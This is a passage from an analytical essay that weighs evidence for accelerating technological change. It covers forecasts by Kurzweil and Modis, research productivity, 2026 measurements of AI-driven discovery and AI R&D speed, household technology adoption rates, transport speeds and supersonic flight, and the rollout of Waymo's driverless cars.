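Modis fitted both an S-curve and an exponential to his milestones to find where we are on the large curve. The S-curve has its midpoint in the mid-1990s, which would mean that people born in the 1940s have lived through more change than anyone before or after them. It puts the next milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The exponential put them in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. That forecast failed. The S-curve may be wrong as well, because if the AI systems of the 2020s count as a milestone, it arrived several years early. Neither Modis nor Kurzweil named a test in advance that could decide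 this.

Modis forecast a ceiling of 72 per cent on American internet use, which the country has since passed by some twenty points. He also expected the European Union to stay near 67 per cent and the rest of the world to rise from 18 to 33 per cent in ten years. He had allowed that a new S-curve might begin after a decade of slow growth, but if a new curve can always follow, the ceiling is meaningless as a limit and his theory is hard to distinguish from Kurzweil's.

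Others look for a physical limit. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, estimated that the internet used 2 per cent of the world's electricity and would use all of it by about 2062 if the information stored on it kept growing exponentially. But his figures for electricity rise linearly, by two percentage points a year. If electricity use had doubled every two years, as he assumed the data would, the internet would have needed the world's entire supply within about eleven years. That did not happen, so computers must have become much more efficient, and Kurzweil's theory predicts such a change of method when a limit approaches. Lahoz-Beltra also thinks that more efficient machines could still make a singularity possible.

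### The cost of new ideas

Chips have improved steadily, but the number of researchers needed to improve them has grown. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the growth that research produces by the amount of research. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth at the same rate.

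Better tools help researchers, but on this evidence the remaining problems get harder faster than the tools improve, an effect that the law of accelerating returns leaves out. Kurzweil's second loop, the growing amount of money and labour, has kept progress going. That loop is also limited, because a country cannot keep doubling its number of researchers once its population stops growing.

Bloom and his colleagues count an idea by the percentage it adds to output. A 2 per cent gain today is a much bigger absolute gain than a 2 per cent gain in 1930, so growth at a constant percentage still means more improvement every year. The same data can therefore be read as showing a rising rate of invention in absolute terms, or a rate that is flat at best in percentage terms. The percentage seems closer to what premise 4 is about, because people mostly notice change in proportion to what they already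 have.

Nordmann compared his grandmother's lifetime with his own and thought that she had seen more change. She was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, plastics, antibiotics and computers, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, saw the information age, the birth-control pill and men on the moon.

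One reader of Nordmann's article began with the same impression, but listed so many changes since 1957 that they ended up disagreeing with him. The list included heart pacemakers, container shipping, bank cards and satellite navigation. A big invention from long ago is easier to remember than fifty smaller recent ones, so memory can also make change seem to be slowing down.

Nordmann's comparison also mixes invention with use. Engineers had built telephones before his grandmother was born, and in 1924 she was still one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. The changes she lived through were largely the spread of earlier inventions. So her life is better evidence about premise 3 than premise 1, and it is very weak evidence about how many inventions researchers made between 1956 and 2008.

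### Discovery in 2026

All of these measures predate AI systems that can do research. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he and the company's AI, Claude, had found together, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. AI also helped to settle a problem that had been open for 87 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when, after an upgrade, answers to long-standing questions started arriving one after another in a single chat thread.

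These proofs are better evidence of acceleration than any list of milestones, because mathematicians had agreed which problems were important, and what would count as solving them, long before anyone solved them. Neither memory nor hindsight can have inflated the count. The proofs show that the rate of discovery has risen in mathematics. But a proof needs no laboratory, factory or clinical trial, so mathematics may be the field where AI can speed up discovery most easily.

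Data from other fields are more mixed. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looks for a change of pace around January 2026 in public records of discoveries. It counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, even a rewritten algorithm that runs faster. According to its August results, quoted in Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply*, the discovery of security flaws in software had accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat, but improvements to algorithms had not sped up dramatically. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that mistakes probably remained. It could not count discoveries that AI companies had not made public.

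In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers from a large online research archive. The number of papers had grown fastest in AI. Papers did not seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and mathematical theorems had no fewer errors than in 2022. Authors were producing more, mostly because they were working in larger teams. Counting papers would therefore have overstated the acceleration. Both studies came before the main run of proofs in the autumn, so they probably understate AI's contribution to mathematics by the end of the year.

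One measure of progress in AI is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen before. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used to train it, would suggest a slowdown.

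The factor of seven is large, but it is measured from a slow starting point. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved over that period mostly through later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. Like transistor density, pretraining loss tracks how good one technology has become and does not measure how often people invent things in general.

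Other measures of AI also point to acceleration, though less of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of what AI systems can do, then tested each curve on data left out of the fit. This is a much stricter test than drawing a line through every available point, as Kurzweil did with his milestones. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to models that reason through a problem before answering.

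METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and it estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be read as one jump followed by progress at the old pace, and the steady acceleration shows up only when the unreleased ones are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.)

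METR's best guess is that Anthropic's own AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If so, Kurzweil's first loop, in which better tools help make better tools, is now working much faster than it did for earlier technologies. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. OpenAI attributes its own acceleration mostly to years of investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

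Hard problems still absorb much of the extra effort. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Progress had only about doubled. Code is one part of the work, but this is roughly the pattern that Bloom and his colleagues found, with effort growing much faster than results. Effort can now grow more quickly, however. A country needs decades to train twice as many scientists, whereas a company can run twice as many AI researchers as soon as it has the chips and electricity for them.

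## How fast communication technologies were adopted

Faster discovery supports premise 3 only if people also adopt new technologies faster. The evidence people most often cite for faster adoption is Kurzweil's chart "Mass Use of Inventions". It covers technologies from the telephone to the web, each of which reached a quarter of the American population in less time than the one before. In his reply to Drum in Washington Monthly, Kurzweil recommended this kind of chart as a better basis for forecasts than the milestone plot.

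Such a chart plots the number of years from a technology's invention until a quarter of Americans had it against the year of its invention. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so adoption times that halve at a steady rate lie on a straight line. Kurzweil (2006) said that the telephone had taken half a century and the web seven years, and he called the trend "better than exponential growth". He took it to show that people are both introducing and adopting new ways of doing things at an accelerating rate, which treats premises 1 and 3 as one claim.

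In March 2014 *The Economist* drew a version of the chart from the data on Kurzweil's website. DeSilver (2014), in *Chart of the Week*, reproduced it for the Pew Research Center as a sign that the web had become a necessity in record time. The news site Vox published a similar graph the same year.

An older table has much the same numbers. Cox and Alm (1997), in *The Economy at Light Speed*, listed eleven products under the heading "The Newer, the Faster". The telephone took 35 years to reach a quarter of the market, television 26, the personal computer 16, the mobile phone 13 and the Internet seven. The table starts television in 1926, the mobile phone in 1983 and the Internet in 1991, as the later charts do, so the table and the charts probably share a source. The essay appeared in the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *1996 Annual Report*, which came out on 19 March 1997. Seven years from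 1991 is 1998, so the Internet's time, the fastest in the table, must have been a forecast.

It was a good forecast. Hannemyr later estimated in *The Internet as Hyperbole* that about 79 million Americans, nearly 30 per cent of the population, were using the Internet in 1999.

Kurzweil's theory requires adoption times to halve every decade, but they have fallen much more slowly. On Cox and Alm's figures, the time to reach a quarter of Americans fell from 35 years for the telephone in 1876 to seven for the web in 1991, so it halved about every fifty years. If it had halved every decade, the web would have taken less than a week. Kurzweil could reply that the halving has itself sped up. The halving time was nearly ninety years between the telephone and the personal computer, and about thirteen between the computer and the web. But only the last few points support a halving time of roughly a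 decade, and that result is very sensitive to the choice of starting dates.

### When the clock starts

In Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up*, Matt Novak attacked Vox's graph, which used Kurzweil's data. The graph dated radio to 1897, presumably for one of Marconi's experiments, and television to 1926, when John Logie Baird first demonstrated it in public. Nobody could buy either for home entertainment in those years. But the graph dated the mobile phone to 1983 and the Internet to 1991, when ordinary Americans could start paying for them. Novak argued that if television is dated from a demonstration, the Internet should be dated from 1969, when the first message was sent between two computers on the Arpanet, and the mobile phone from the mid-1970s. Vox corrected several dates, but The New Atlantis complained that Vox kept its conclusion.

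The table below applies each rule to all the technologies. The years when they reached a quarter of the market come from Cox and Alm, most of the first demonstration dates from Novak, and most of the launch dates from Hannemyr.

| Technology | Reached a quarter | Time from first demonstration | Time from public launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1911 | 35 years (1876) | 33 years (1878) |
| Radio | 1928 | 31 years (1897) | 8 years (1920) |
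| Television | 1952 | 26 years (1926) | 7 years (1945) |
| Personal computer | 1991 | – | 16 years (1975) |
| Mobile phone | 1996 | about 21 years (mid-1970s) | 13 years (1983) |
| Internet | 1998 | 29 years (1969) | 9 years (1989) |

Measured from first demonstration, the Internet was adopted more slowly than television and only six years faster than the telephone. Measured from launch, the telephone was adopted very slowly, but radio and television were adopted faster than anything that came later. The steep fall in Kurzweil's chart appears only if the early technologies are measured from first demonstration and the recent ones from launch.

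Radio's adoption time also depends on the start date. Cox and Alm start in 1906, which gives 22 years and makes radio faster than television. Starting in 1897 gives 31 years, which puts radio between the telephone and television.

Cox and Alm have a similar problem with the video recorder and the microwave oven, which were invented in the early 1950s and took 34 and 30 years to reach a quarter of households. They say both still illustrate the speed-up, because fewer than 1 per cent of households had either when the microprocessor arrived in 1971, and a quarter had both by 1986. But this counts from when the products became cheap enough to sell instead of from their invention. Counted the same way, television would start in 1945 and take seven years.

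No starting date for measuring adoption is obviously right. Hannemyr lists seven candidates for the Internet, from the invention of packet switching in 1964 to the Mosaic browser in 1993. He tried to pick the year when people settled on what each technology was for. For the telephone he chose 1878, when an exchange in New Haven let 21 subscribers call one another. Until then, some people had thought of the telephone as a way to send opera to distant listeners or to monitor an office from home.

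Arguably, adoption time should start at the invention and include any years in the laboratory, because the argument from accelerating change is about how soon inventions affect people. But if we count this way for every technology, the acceleration over the twentieth century mostly disappears.

Another option is to ignore starting dates and time how long a product takes to get from one level of penetration to another. Jerry Neumann, an investor, did this in Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration*, using data on American households:

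| Product | From 10% to 25% | From 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 6 years | 6 years |
| Television | 4 years | 5 years |
| Personal computer | 9 years | 15 years |

The computer took 24 years to get from a tenth of homes to three-quarters, while television took nine. Neumann thinks the computer spread more slowly because it was intimidating. A family could listen to a new radio the evening they brought it home, but a family with a computer in 1981 had to work out what it was for.

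Novak found that television took five years to go from about 5 per cent of homes to 50 per cent, though he thought this measure was as arbitrary as the others. A measure that starts at 5 or 10 per cent also leaves out the slow early years, when only enthusiasts own the product. If the speed-up happened mainly in those years, Neumann's table would not show it.

### People, households and cars

The threshold in Kurzweil's chart is labeled as a quarter of the population, but Cox and Alm mostly counted households. A household telephone served the whole family, so a quarter of households was also roughly a quarter of the people. A mobile phone serves one person, and Cox and Alm measured its spread by the number of phones per registered passenger car. America had about half as many passenger cars as people, so when the mobile phone reached "a quarter" in 1996, only about one American in eight had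 one.

Counting people can also mislead. In the late 1990s speakers and journalists often said that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 years, and the Internet four. Hannemyr found several hundred versions of this claim, many with no source, and traced the figures to a graph that the investment bank Morgan Stanley published in 1997. The US Department of Commerce put them into words in 1998, and a report for the European Commission copied them six months later. A British newspaper supplement then changed "the Internet" to "the world wide web" and cut the time to just over three years. Finally, a Scandinavian book applied the figures to the whole world.

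The graph wrongly implied that only 28 per cent of Americans used radio in 1960. The Department of Commerce also measured the Internet's adoption from 1993, although the country already had more than six million Internet users by about then. Commercial online services such as America Online added another eight million or so when they connected their existing customers in 1994 and 1995.

Hannemyr made his own estimates of user numbers by multiplying the number of households with each technology by the average household size. Ten years after launch, radio had 56 million American users, television 80 million and the Internet 79 million, while the telephone took about 43 years to reach 50 million. But the country had more than twice as many people in 1999 as in 1930, so a fixed target of 50 million is easier for recent technologies to reach. After ten years, radio and television had each reached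 more than 45 per cent of the population, and the Internet 30 per cent or less. His method counts everyone in a household as a user, which probably overstates Internet use more than radio use, since more people can work a radio.

### New services and replacements

The one large difference left after these corrections is that the telephone spread much more slowly than the technologies that followed it. In 1960, more than eighty years after its invention, it was in 78 per cent of American homes, according to Knight Foundation's *Knight Digital Access Update* (2014). The mobile phone spread far faster. Cox and Alm treat this difference in speed as part of a general speed-up, but it has other explanations.

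A telephone company had to run a wire to each house, and the last houses were the most expensive to reach. A telephone was also not very useful until enough other people had one (World Economic Forum, 2018). In 1900 a new subscriber had few people to call, and calling relatives every Sunday was not yet a habit. The first person with a mobile phone, however, could already call every telephone in the country. Radio needed no wires to the house and was adopted rapidly in the 1920s and 1930s, while the wired telephone was still spreading across the country (The Geography of Transport Systems, *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025*).

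*Dangerous S-Curves Ahead!*, by a historian of computing at The Computer Boys, makes the same point about recorded music. The iPod spread faster than the Sony Walkman, and the Walkman faster than the phonograph, which looks like acceleration. But by the time the iPod arrived, people were already used to carrying music around with a Walkman, and the music business and its copyright arrangements had developed over decades of selling records. The iPod therefore spread fastest while requiring the least change from its owners. Few people would say that replacing a Walkman with an iPod was a bigger change than hearing recorded music for the first time.

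This disagreement is about whether to count products or technologies. Counting products gives each new device its own adoption curve, with the later curves steeper, while counting technologies makes the phonograph, the Walkman and the iPod stages in one curve more than a century long. For premise 3, the technology is usually the better unit, because people adapt to recorded music once and then mostly swap one device for another.

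Discounting a technology's fast adoption because it replaced an older one can go too far, since almost any invention replaces something. Television was partly radio with pictures, and its audience was already used to evening broadcasts, so its fast spread is only partly evidence that adoption was fast in the 1950s. Some replacements also bring large changes, as mobile phones did by making it possible to call a person instead of a building.

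Another problem is that a chart of adoption times leaves out technologies that have not yet succeeded. A chart from 1997 can include something that began in 1983 only if it took fourteen years or less to spread, while something from 1900 could have taken up to 97. Recent technologies that spread slowly are therefore missing, and the average adoption time falls towards the present even if nothing has sped up. *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, published in 2019 by the technology policy think tank ITIF, mentions home robots (on sale since 2002), Fitbits (2007) and consumer 3D printers (2010). None of them was in anywhere near half of American homes. ITIF also argues that most Americans were too poor to buy a telephone when it was new, however useful it might have been.

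### Fast at the end of a wave

Neumann explains these differences by arguing that innovations come in waves, each built on a common foundation, and that adoption is slow at the start of a wave and fast at its end. Electric light spread slowly because people first had to build power stations, string up wires and choose between direct and alternating current. Once that was done, makers of later electrical products only had to add a plug. By the time television went on sale, most homes had electricity.

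The personal computer spread slowly because it came at the start of a new wave, while video recorders sold fast in the same years because they came at the end of the old one. According to Neumann, we notice when change speeds up and forget the slow start that followed the last fast period. This would also explain why people felt overwhelmed by change in earlier periods. ITIF quotes the futurist Alvin Toffler, who wrote in 1970, near the end of the electrical wave, that the changes of his time were "nothing less than the second great divide in human history".

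Neumann also points out that communication is now practically instantaneous. If faster news of a product helped speed up adoption, there is little more speed to gain from it. He concludes that people who argue for a singularity from adoption speeds are wrong.

His figures fit the theory, but three products are too few to test it, and nobody has a clear rule for when a wave starts and ends. The Internet is hard to fit because it reached a quarter of Americans about nine years after its launch, when the personal computer was still years away from reaching three-quarters of homes. A defender could say that the Internet came later in the wave than the computer did, but if products can be placed that freely within a wave, the theory can explain nearly any adoption time.

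If the theory is right, products that spread fast often change very little. About a third of American households owned an electric carving knife seven years after its invention. The electric blender took three times as long to reach that share, but many more households have one today. Neumann goes further, saying that fast adoption deserves scepticism more than anything else. That seems too strong, because television spread faster than almost anything and changed what most families did in the evening.

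### Larger samples

A chart of famous products depends on who picks them, so marketing researchers have compared many products at once. In 1992 one of them fitted diffusion curves to a large set of home appliances, calculated in several ways how fast each had spread, and found no statistical relationship between speed and the year the appliance came on the market. Later researchers argued that the estimation method was biased, and most work since then has found some acceleration.

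Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, examined 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996. He fitted S-curves to all of them together and measured speed by the steepness of the curve, the α in Modis's equation. A product takes about 4.4/α years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling. The average α was 0.48, which corresponds to about nine years, and α rose by about 0.09 per decade.

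A product that reached 5 per cent of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling. One that reached 5 per cent in 1980 took 6.9 years. The time halved in 34 years, so the speed of adoption grew by about 2 per cent a year. The halving every decade that Kurzweil claims would require growth of about 7 per cent a year.

Van den Bulte attributed part of the trend to rising purchasing power and changes in unemployment, part to changes in the population, and the rest to the kind of product. For example, products with several competing standards, such as video recorders and personal computers, spread faster than others once they had passed 5 per cent, and they happened to come late in the period. These factors accounted for almost all the differences in speed between the products and left no trend for changing tastes or the passage of time to explain.

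This is the best evidence that the acceleration in household products is economic, but incomes rose fairly steadily over these decades, and so did many other things that might speed up adoption, such as advertising and the speed of news. With 31 products, it is hard to separate the effects of these causes, so some of the effect attributed to income may be due to the others. Products that needed a large outside investment, such as radio and television with their stations, also spread faster after reaching 5 per cent adoption, but a measure that begins there does not include the wait for those stations.

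A 2010 study examined the early years after launch for 39 generations of technology in 12 markets, from television sets and video game consoles to steelmaking. A generation is a version that works in a noticeably new way, as the DVD player did after the video recorder. The researchers measured the time from launch to "takeoff", when slow early sales turn into rapid growth. On average, this took 17 years for products from before 1940, less than four years for those from between 1940 and 1980, and about a year and a half for those from after 1980.

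The average wait before takeoff also fell from 7.3 years for the first generation in a market to 5.6 for the second and 2.9 for the third. The video recorder took five years to take off, while rival standards competed. The DVD player took one, because the main companies had agreed on a standard beforehand and its price halved within two years. Although this pattern resembles what Neumann's waves would predict, only launch date mattered when the researchers compared its effect with that of product generation. On this evidence, a first-generation product from 1990 would take off about as fast as a third-generation one from the same year.

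After takeoff, adoption grew at the same rate from one generation of technology to the next in every market except steelmaking. New generations did not arrive at shorter intervals either, and in five of the twelve markets, including television and personal computers, the intervals got longer. This counts against the view that inventors always replace the old method faster than before.

### How much acceleration is left

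Some of the acceleration is real. If the two studies are combined, very roughly because their products differ, a typical product of the 1930s or 1940s took about thirty years after launch to reach nearly everyone who would ever buy it, while one from around 1980 took eight or nine. The time therefore halved about every 25 years, even on a reading that favours Kurzweil.

Adoption sped up mostly because the wait before takeoff got shorter, and that wait can't get much shorter. If it is already down to a year and a half, another century of progress could cut it by at most that much. Any larger speed-up has to come from the growth phase, where Van den Bulte's trend is slow and follows the economy. At 2 per cent a year, adoption would be about seven times faster after a century, while Kurzweil expects invention to be about a thousand times faster.

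A defender of premise 3 can correctly say that invention speeds up adoption indirectly by raising incomes, but this effect works through wages and prices, so it arrives at the pace of economic growth. Income also bears on whether new technologies must wait their turn for the same household budgets. Van den Bulte found that how expensive a product was had a sizeable effect on how fast it spread, and that this speed varied with purchasing power and unemployment, as you would expect if households buy new things when they can afford them. Households now seem to work through these purchases faster than they did in 1946, mainly because they are richer.

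## How fast transport changed

Households adopted new products somewhat faster as the twentieth century went on. Travel speeds, however, rose for more than a century and then stopped, so people who doubt that technology as a whole is accelerating often cite transport as a counterexample.

In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), the economist Robert Gordon treats travel speed as the best illustration of progress that can happen only once. Until 1830, he writes, "the hoof and the sail" limited how fast passengers and freight could move. Speeds then rose steadily until the Boeing 707 arrived in 1958, and they have not risen since.

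The table gives rough speeds for ordinary travellers. The figures, except the date of the 707, come from *Toward Green Mobility* (Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer, 1998).

| Way of travelling | Commercial from | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | – | 5 km/h |
| Horse | – | 20 km/h, for several hours |
| Railway | about 1830 | 60 km/h between European cities in the 1990s |
| Car | 1890s | 40–50 km/h |
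| Jet airliner | 1958 (Boeing 707) | 600 km/h, including take-off and landing |

These speeds are well below the records for each vehicle, because trains stop and cars sit in traffic. The car is no faster than the train, but it leaves from the traveller's own door at any time.

An airliner is about thirty times as fast as a horse. If that gain came steadily between 1830 and 1958, speed doubled about every 26 years. If it had kept doubling at that rate, airliners in 2026 would average about 3,700 km/h and fly from New York to London in an hour and a half. The flight actually takes around seven hours, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026).

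### An extrapolation from 1961

Around 1960, people had good reasons to expect speeds to keep rising. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer who also wrote science fiction, described a curve of top speeds that the US Air Force's research office had drawn in 1953. By his account, Air Force officers used the curve to predict that a craft would reach orbital speed late in 1957, which is when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Stine expected a person to reach orbit in 1961, and Yuri Gagarin did so that April.

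Stine noticed that each kind of vehicle got faster and then levelled off, but a new kind always took over. Kurzweil later described computing in the same way. Stine's overall curve bent upwards even on logarithmic paper, and he concluded that people would travel at "near-infinite speeds by 1982". The doomsday equation of the year before had also led to a definite date. Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach such speeds, but he took the curve as evidence that a breakthrough must be coming.

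His other curves also went to infinity before 2000. One implied that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and another implied that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the sun produces.

The futurist Alvin Toffler made a similar case in 1970. According to Resilience, he cited speeds of 100 miles per hour for steam trains in the 1880s, 400 for aeroplanes in 1938 and 18,000 for space capsules in the 1960s, and said that the line on a graph of these speeds would "leap vertically off the page".

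Damien Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, argued that Stine had joined up "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". He pointed out that athletes regularly break records, but nobody expects a runner to finish a mile in a tenth of a second. The early points on the curve are also speeds that many people could reach on a horse or a train, while the last ones are those of test pilots and rockets. Stine was extrapolating what engineers could build, and most travellers never used the fastest machines.

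### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Air resistance is the main physical limit on transport speeds. Ausubel and colleagues note that above about 100 km/h, it accounts for most of the energy a vehicle needs. Drag rises with roughly the square of speed, so at a given height a vehicle going twice as fast needs about four times as much energy per kilometre to overcome it. Aeroplanes reduce drag by flying high, where the air is thin. Flying too slowly also wastes energy, because a plane has to keep pushing air downwards to stay up. The most efficient speed for airliners is a little below the speed of sound, near which drag rises sharply. Gordon says airliners now fly slower than in 1958 to save fuel.

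A plane flying faster than sound also creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land after public pressure over noise, according to *New York to Los Angeles in 3 hours?* (2025). Flights over the ocean remained legal.

Concorde, which Britain and France developed together, entered service in 1976. It travelled at twice the speed of sound, and in 1977 it flew from New York to London in just under three and a half hours. Its engines had afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN says these made the plane extremely loud and heavy on fuel. Only fourteen Concordes carried airline passengers, all for British Airways or Air France, and both airlines retired them in 2003. No airline has offered supersonic flights since.

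The ban on supersonic flight over land can't fully explain this, because the two airlines also gave up the Atlantic route, where it was legal. But the ban made a commercial problem worse by ruling out routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which left fewer planes over which to spread the cost of development.

Faster flights also matter less to most people than the curves suggest. Ausubel and colleagues report that people in very different countries travel for about an hour a day on average, and that 80 per cent of all mileage is within 50 km of home. In the 1990s the average German took one flight a year. Halving the flight time would save a few hours a year, and most people would not pay much for that.

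A successor to Concorde is now closer than it has been for decades. Boom Supersonic, an American company, has 130 orders and pre-orders for Overture, an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers paying roughly business-class fares. Overture would fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound, slower than Concorde. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other engine makers were not interested, so Boom is building its own engine. It first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026.

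Boom planned to start flights in 2029, but its founder has conceded that they may come one or two years late, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. The company will first put the engine core into gas turbines for AI data centres, and hopes this will pay for the airliner. The first customer for those turbines pulled out in September.

The law is changing too, but slowly. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that the agency published only a proposal, seven months after the deadline. The proposal would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom's pressure at ground level stays within a very low limit. Airlines would still need further rules on take-off and landing noise. The FAA says in *The Next Era of Supersonic Flight* that fast flights across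 the country "may become a reality in the next decade".

Although planes stopped getting faster, the way people travelled kept changing. Ausubel and colleagues calculated in 1998 that the distance people flew had grown fiftyfold in fifty years. Most of the jet's effect on ordinary life came after 1958, as more people could afford to fly.

### Canals, railways and roads

Vehicles also need networks, and these take decades to build. In *Time for a Change*, Grubler (1997) fitted S-curves to American transport networks and measured how long each took to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of its maximum length.

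| Network | From 10% to 90% | Midpoint | Size compared with canals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | 31 years | 1835 | about 4,000 miles at the peak |
| Railways | 55 years | 1891 | roughly 10 times |
| Surfaced roads | 64 years | 1946 | roughly 100 times |

On these round figures, Americans built about fifty times as many miles of road each year as they had built of canal. The roads still took twice as long because the total mileage grew even more. The durations are uncertain by several years. *Technological Rates of Change*, a set of slides by the Yale professor Graedel, gives 24 years for the same canals.

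Graedel also lists how long systems of different sizes took to spread. Colour television took about 15 years to replace black-and-white in the United States. Cars took about 16 years to replace horses in France and Britain. Railways took about 60 years to spread across the world, and coal took about 110 years to replace wood. Larger systems spread more slowly because they cost more and depend on other systems. American railways grew together with the telegraph, and cars needed oil pipelines and filling stations as well as roads.

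Countries that adopt a technology later usually adopt it faster. Britain began adopting cars rapidly around 1930 and Japan in the 1950s, and in both the car spread faster than in the United States, which had started around 1910. But in the 1990s both still had fewer cars per person than America. Grubler thinks this is typical, because early adopters have more time to build their towns and habits around a technology.

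Ausubel and colleagues estimate that a transport network takes 50 to 100 years to build and about 100 years to reach full use by consumers. Railways began in the 1820s, and passenger use peaked in the 1920s. Airways, the newest network, were still growing, and the researchers expected them to carry half of American intercity travel by about 2025.

They also thought that new systems arrive about every half century, so the next should appear around 2000. They expected it to be the maglev, a train that floats on magnets, and pointed to a planned line between Hamburg and Berlin. Germany cancelled that line in 2000, and the best-known commercial maglev since then is a 30-kilometre airport link in Shanghai. The half-century interval was based on three or four networks, so it was weak evidence for a date, but the estimates of how long networks take to build do not depend on it.

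Grubler's work also bears on whether inventions have to be adopted in turn because they need the same resources. He examined 265 cases of technical and social change in the United States, which took an average of 41 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. He concluded that individual technologies spread no faster than they used to, other things being equal, but that many more are spreading at once. If so, slow adoption would not defeat the argument from accelerating change.

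But Grubler's average rate of change for the whole country rose unevenly, with peaks around 1840, 1912 and 1970, and fell in the decades after 1970. He explains the peaks by clusters of technologies, such as cars, oil and roads, that depend on one another and so grow and level off together. He also warns that the long-run rise may exist only because his sample includes more recent cases. His evidence therefore supports overlapping adoption within a cluster better than steady acceleration from one cluster to the next.

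### Replacing the vehicles

Even where roads already exist, a better vehicle spreads only as people replace their old ones. Cars went from 10 to 90 per cent of all cars and horses on American roads in about 12 years. Half a century later, catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, took the same time to spread through the fleet. Grubler suggests this is probably because working horses and cars both last ten to twelve years.

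Suppose cars last exactly 12 years and the fleet stays the same size. If every car sold from tomorrow were of a new type, half the fleet would be new after six years and all of it after twelve. But sales of a new type usually take time to build up. If its share of sales rose evenly from zero to 100 per cent over ten years, it would make up half the fleet after 11 years and all of it after 22. Inventing the car sooner, or making it better, would do little to shorten this turnover unless owners scrapped working vehicles.

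Faster invention can even slow replacement if people put off buying because they expect something better next year. Governments can speed up replacement by paying owners to scrap old cars, but they then have to pay for the cars' remaining years of use.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars need no new roads, and a taxi company can buy them without waiting for families to replace their own cars. They are therefore a good test of whether transport can now change faster. Google began its project in 2009, and the engineers had freeways in mind from the start, according to *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron, 2025). Waymo, which grew out of the project, opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, sixteen years after the project began.

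A year after that, Fortune reported that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Americans make three or four trips a day, or about eight billion a week in total, so Waymo carried roughly one trip in sixteen thousand. Seventeen years of development had barely changed how Americans travel. Driverless cars could still spread quickly from here, since every S-curve starts this low.

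On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every other state.

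Waymo says its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer serious ones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). These figures are compatible with the freeway ban. Fortune reported that the injury figure comes from driverless miles up to June 2026, when Waymo had offered freeway rides for only about six months, so most of those miles were probably on city streets. The crash figures also don't count incidents in which a car drives through roadworks without hitting anyone.

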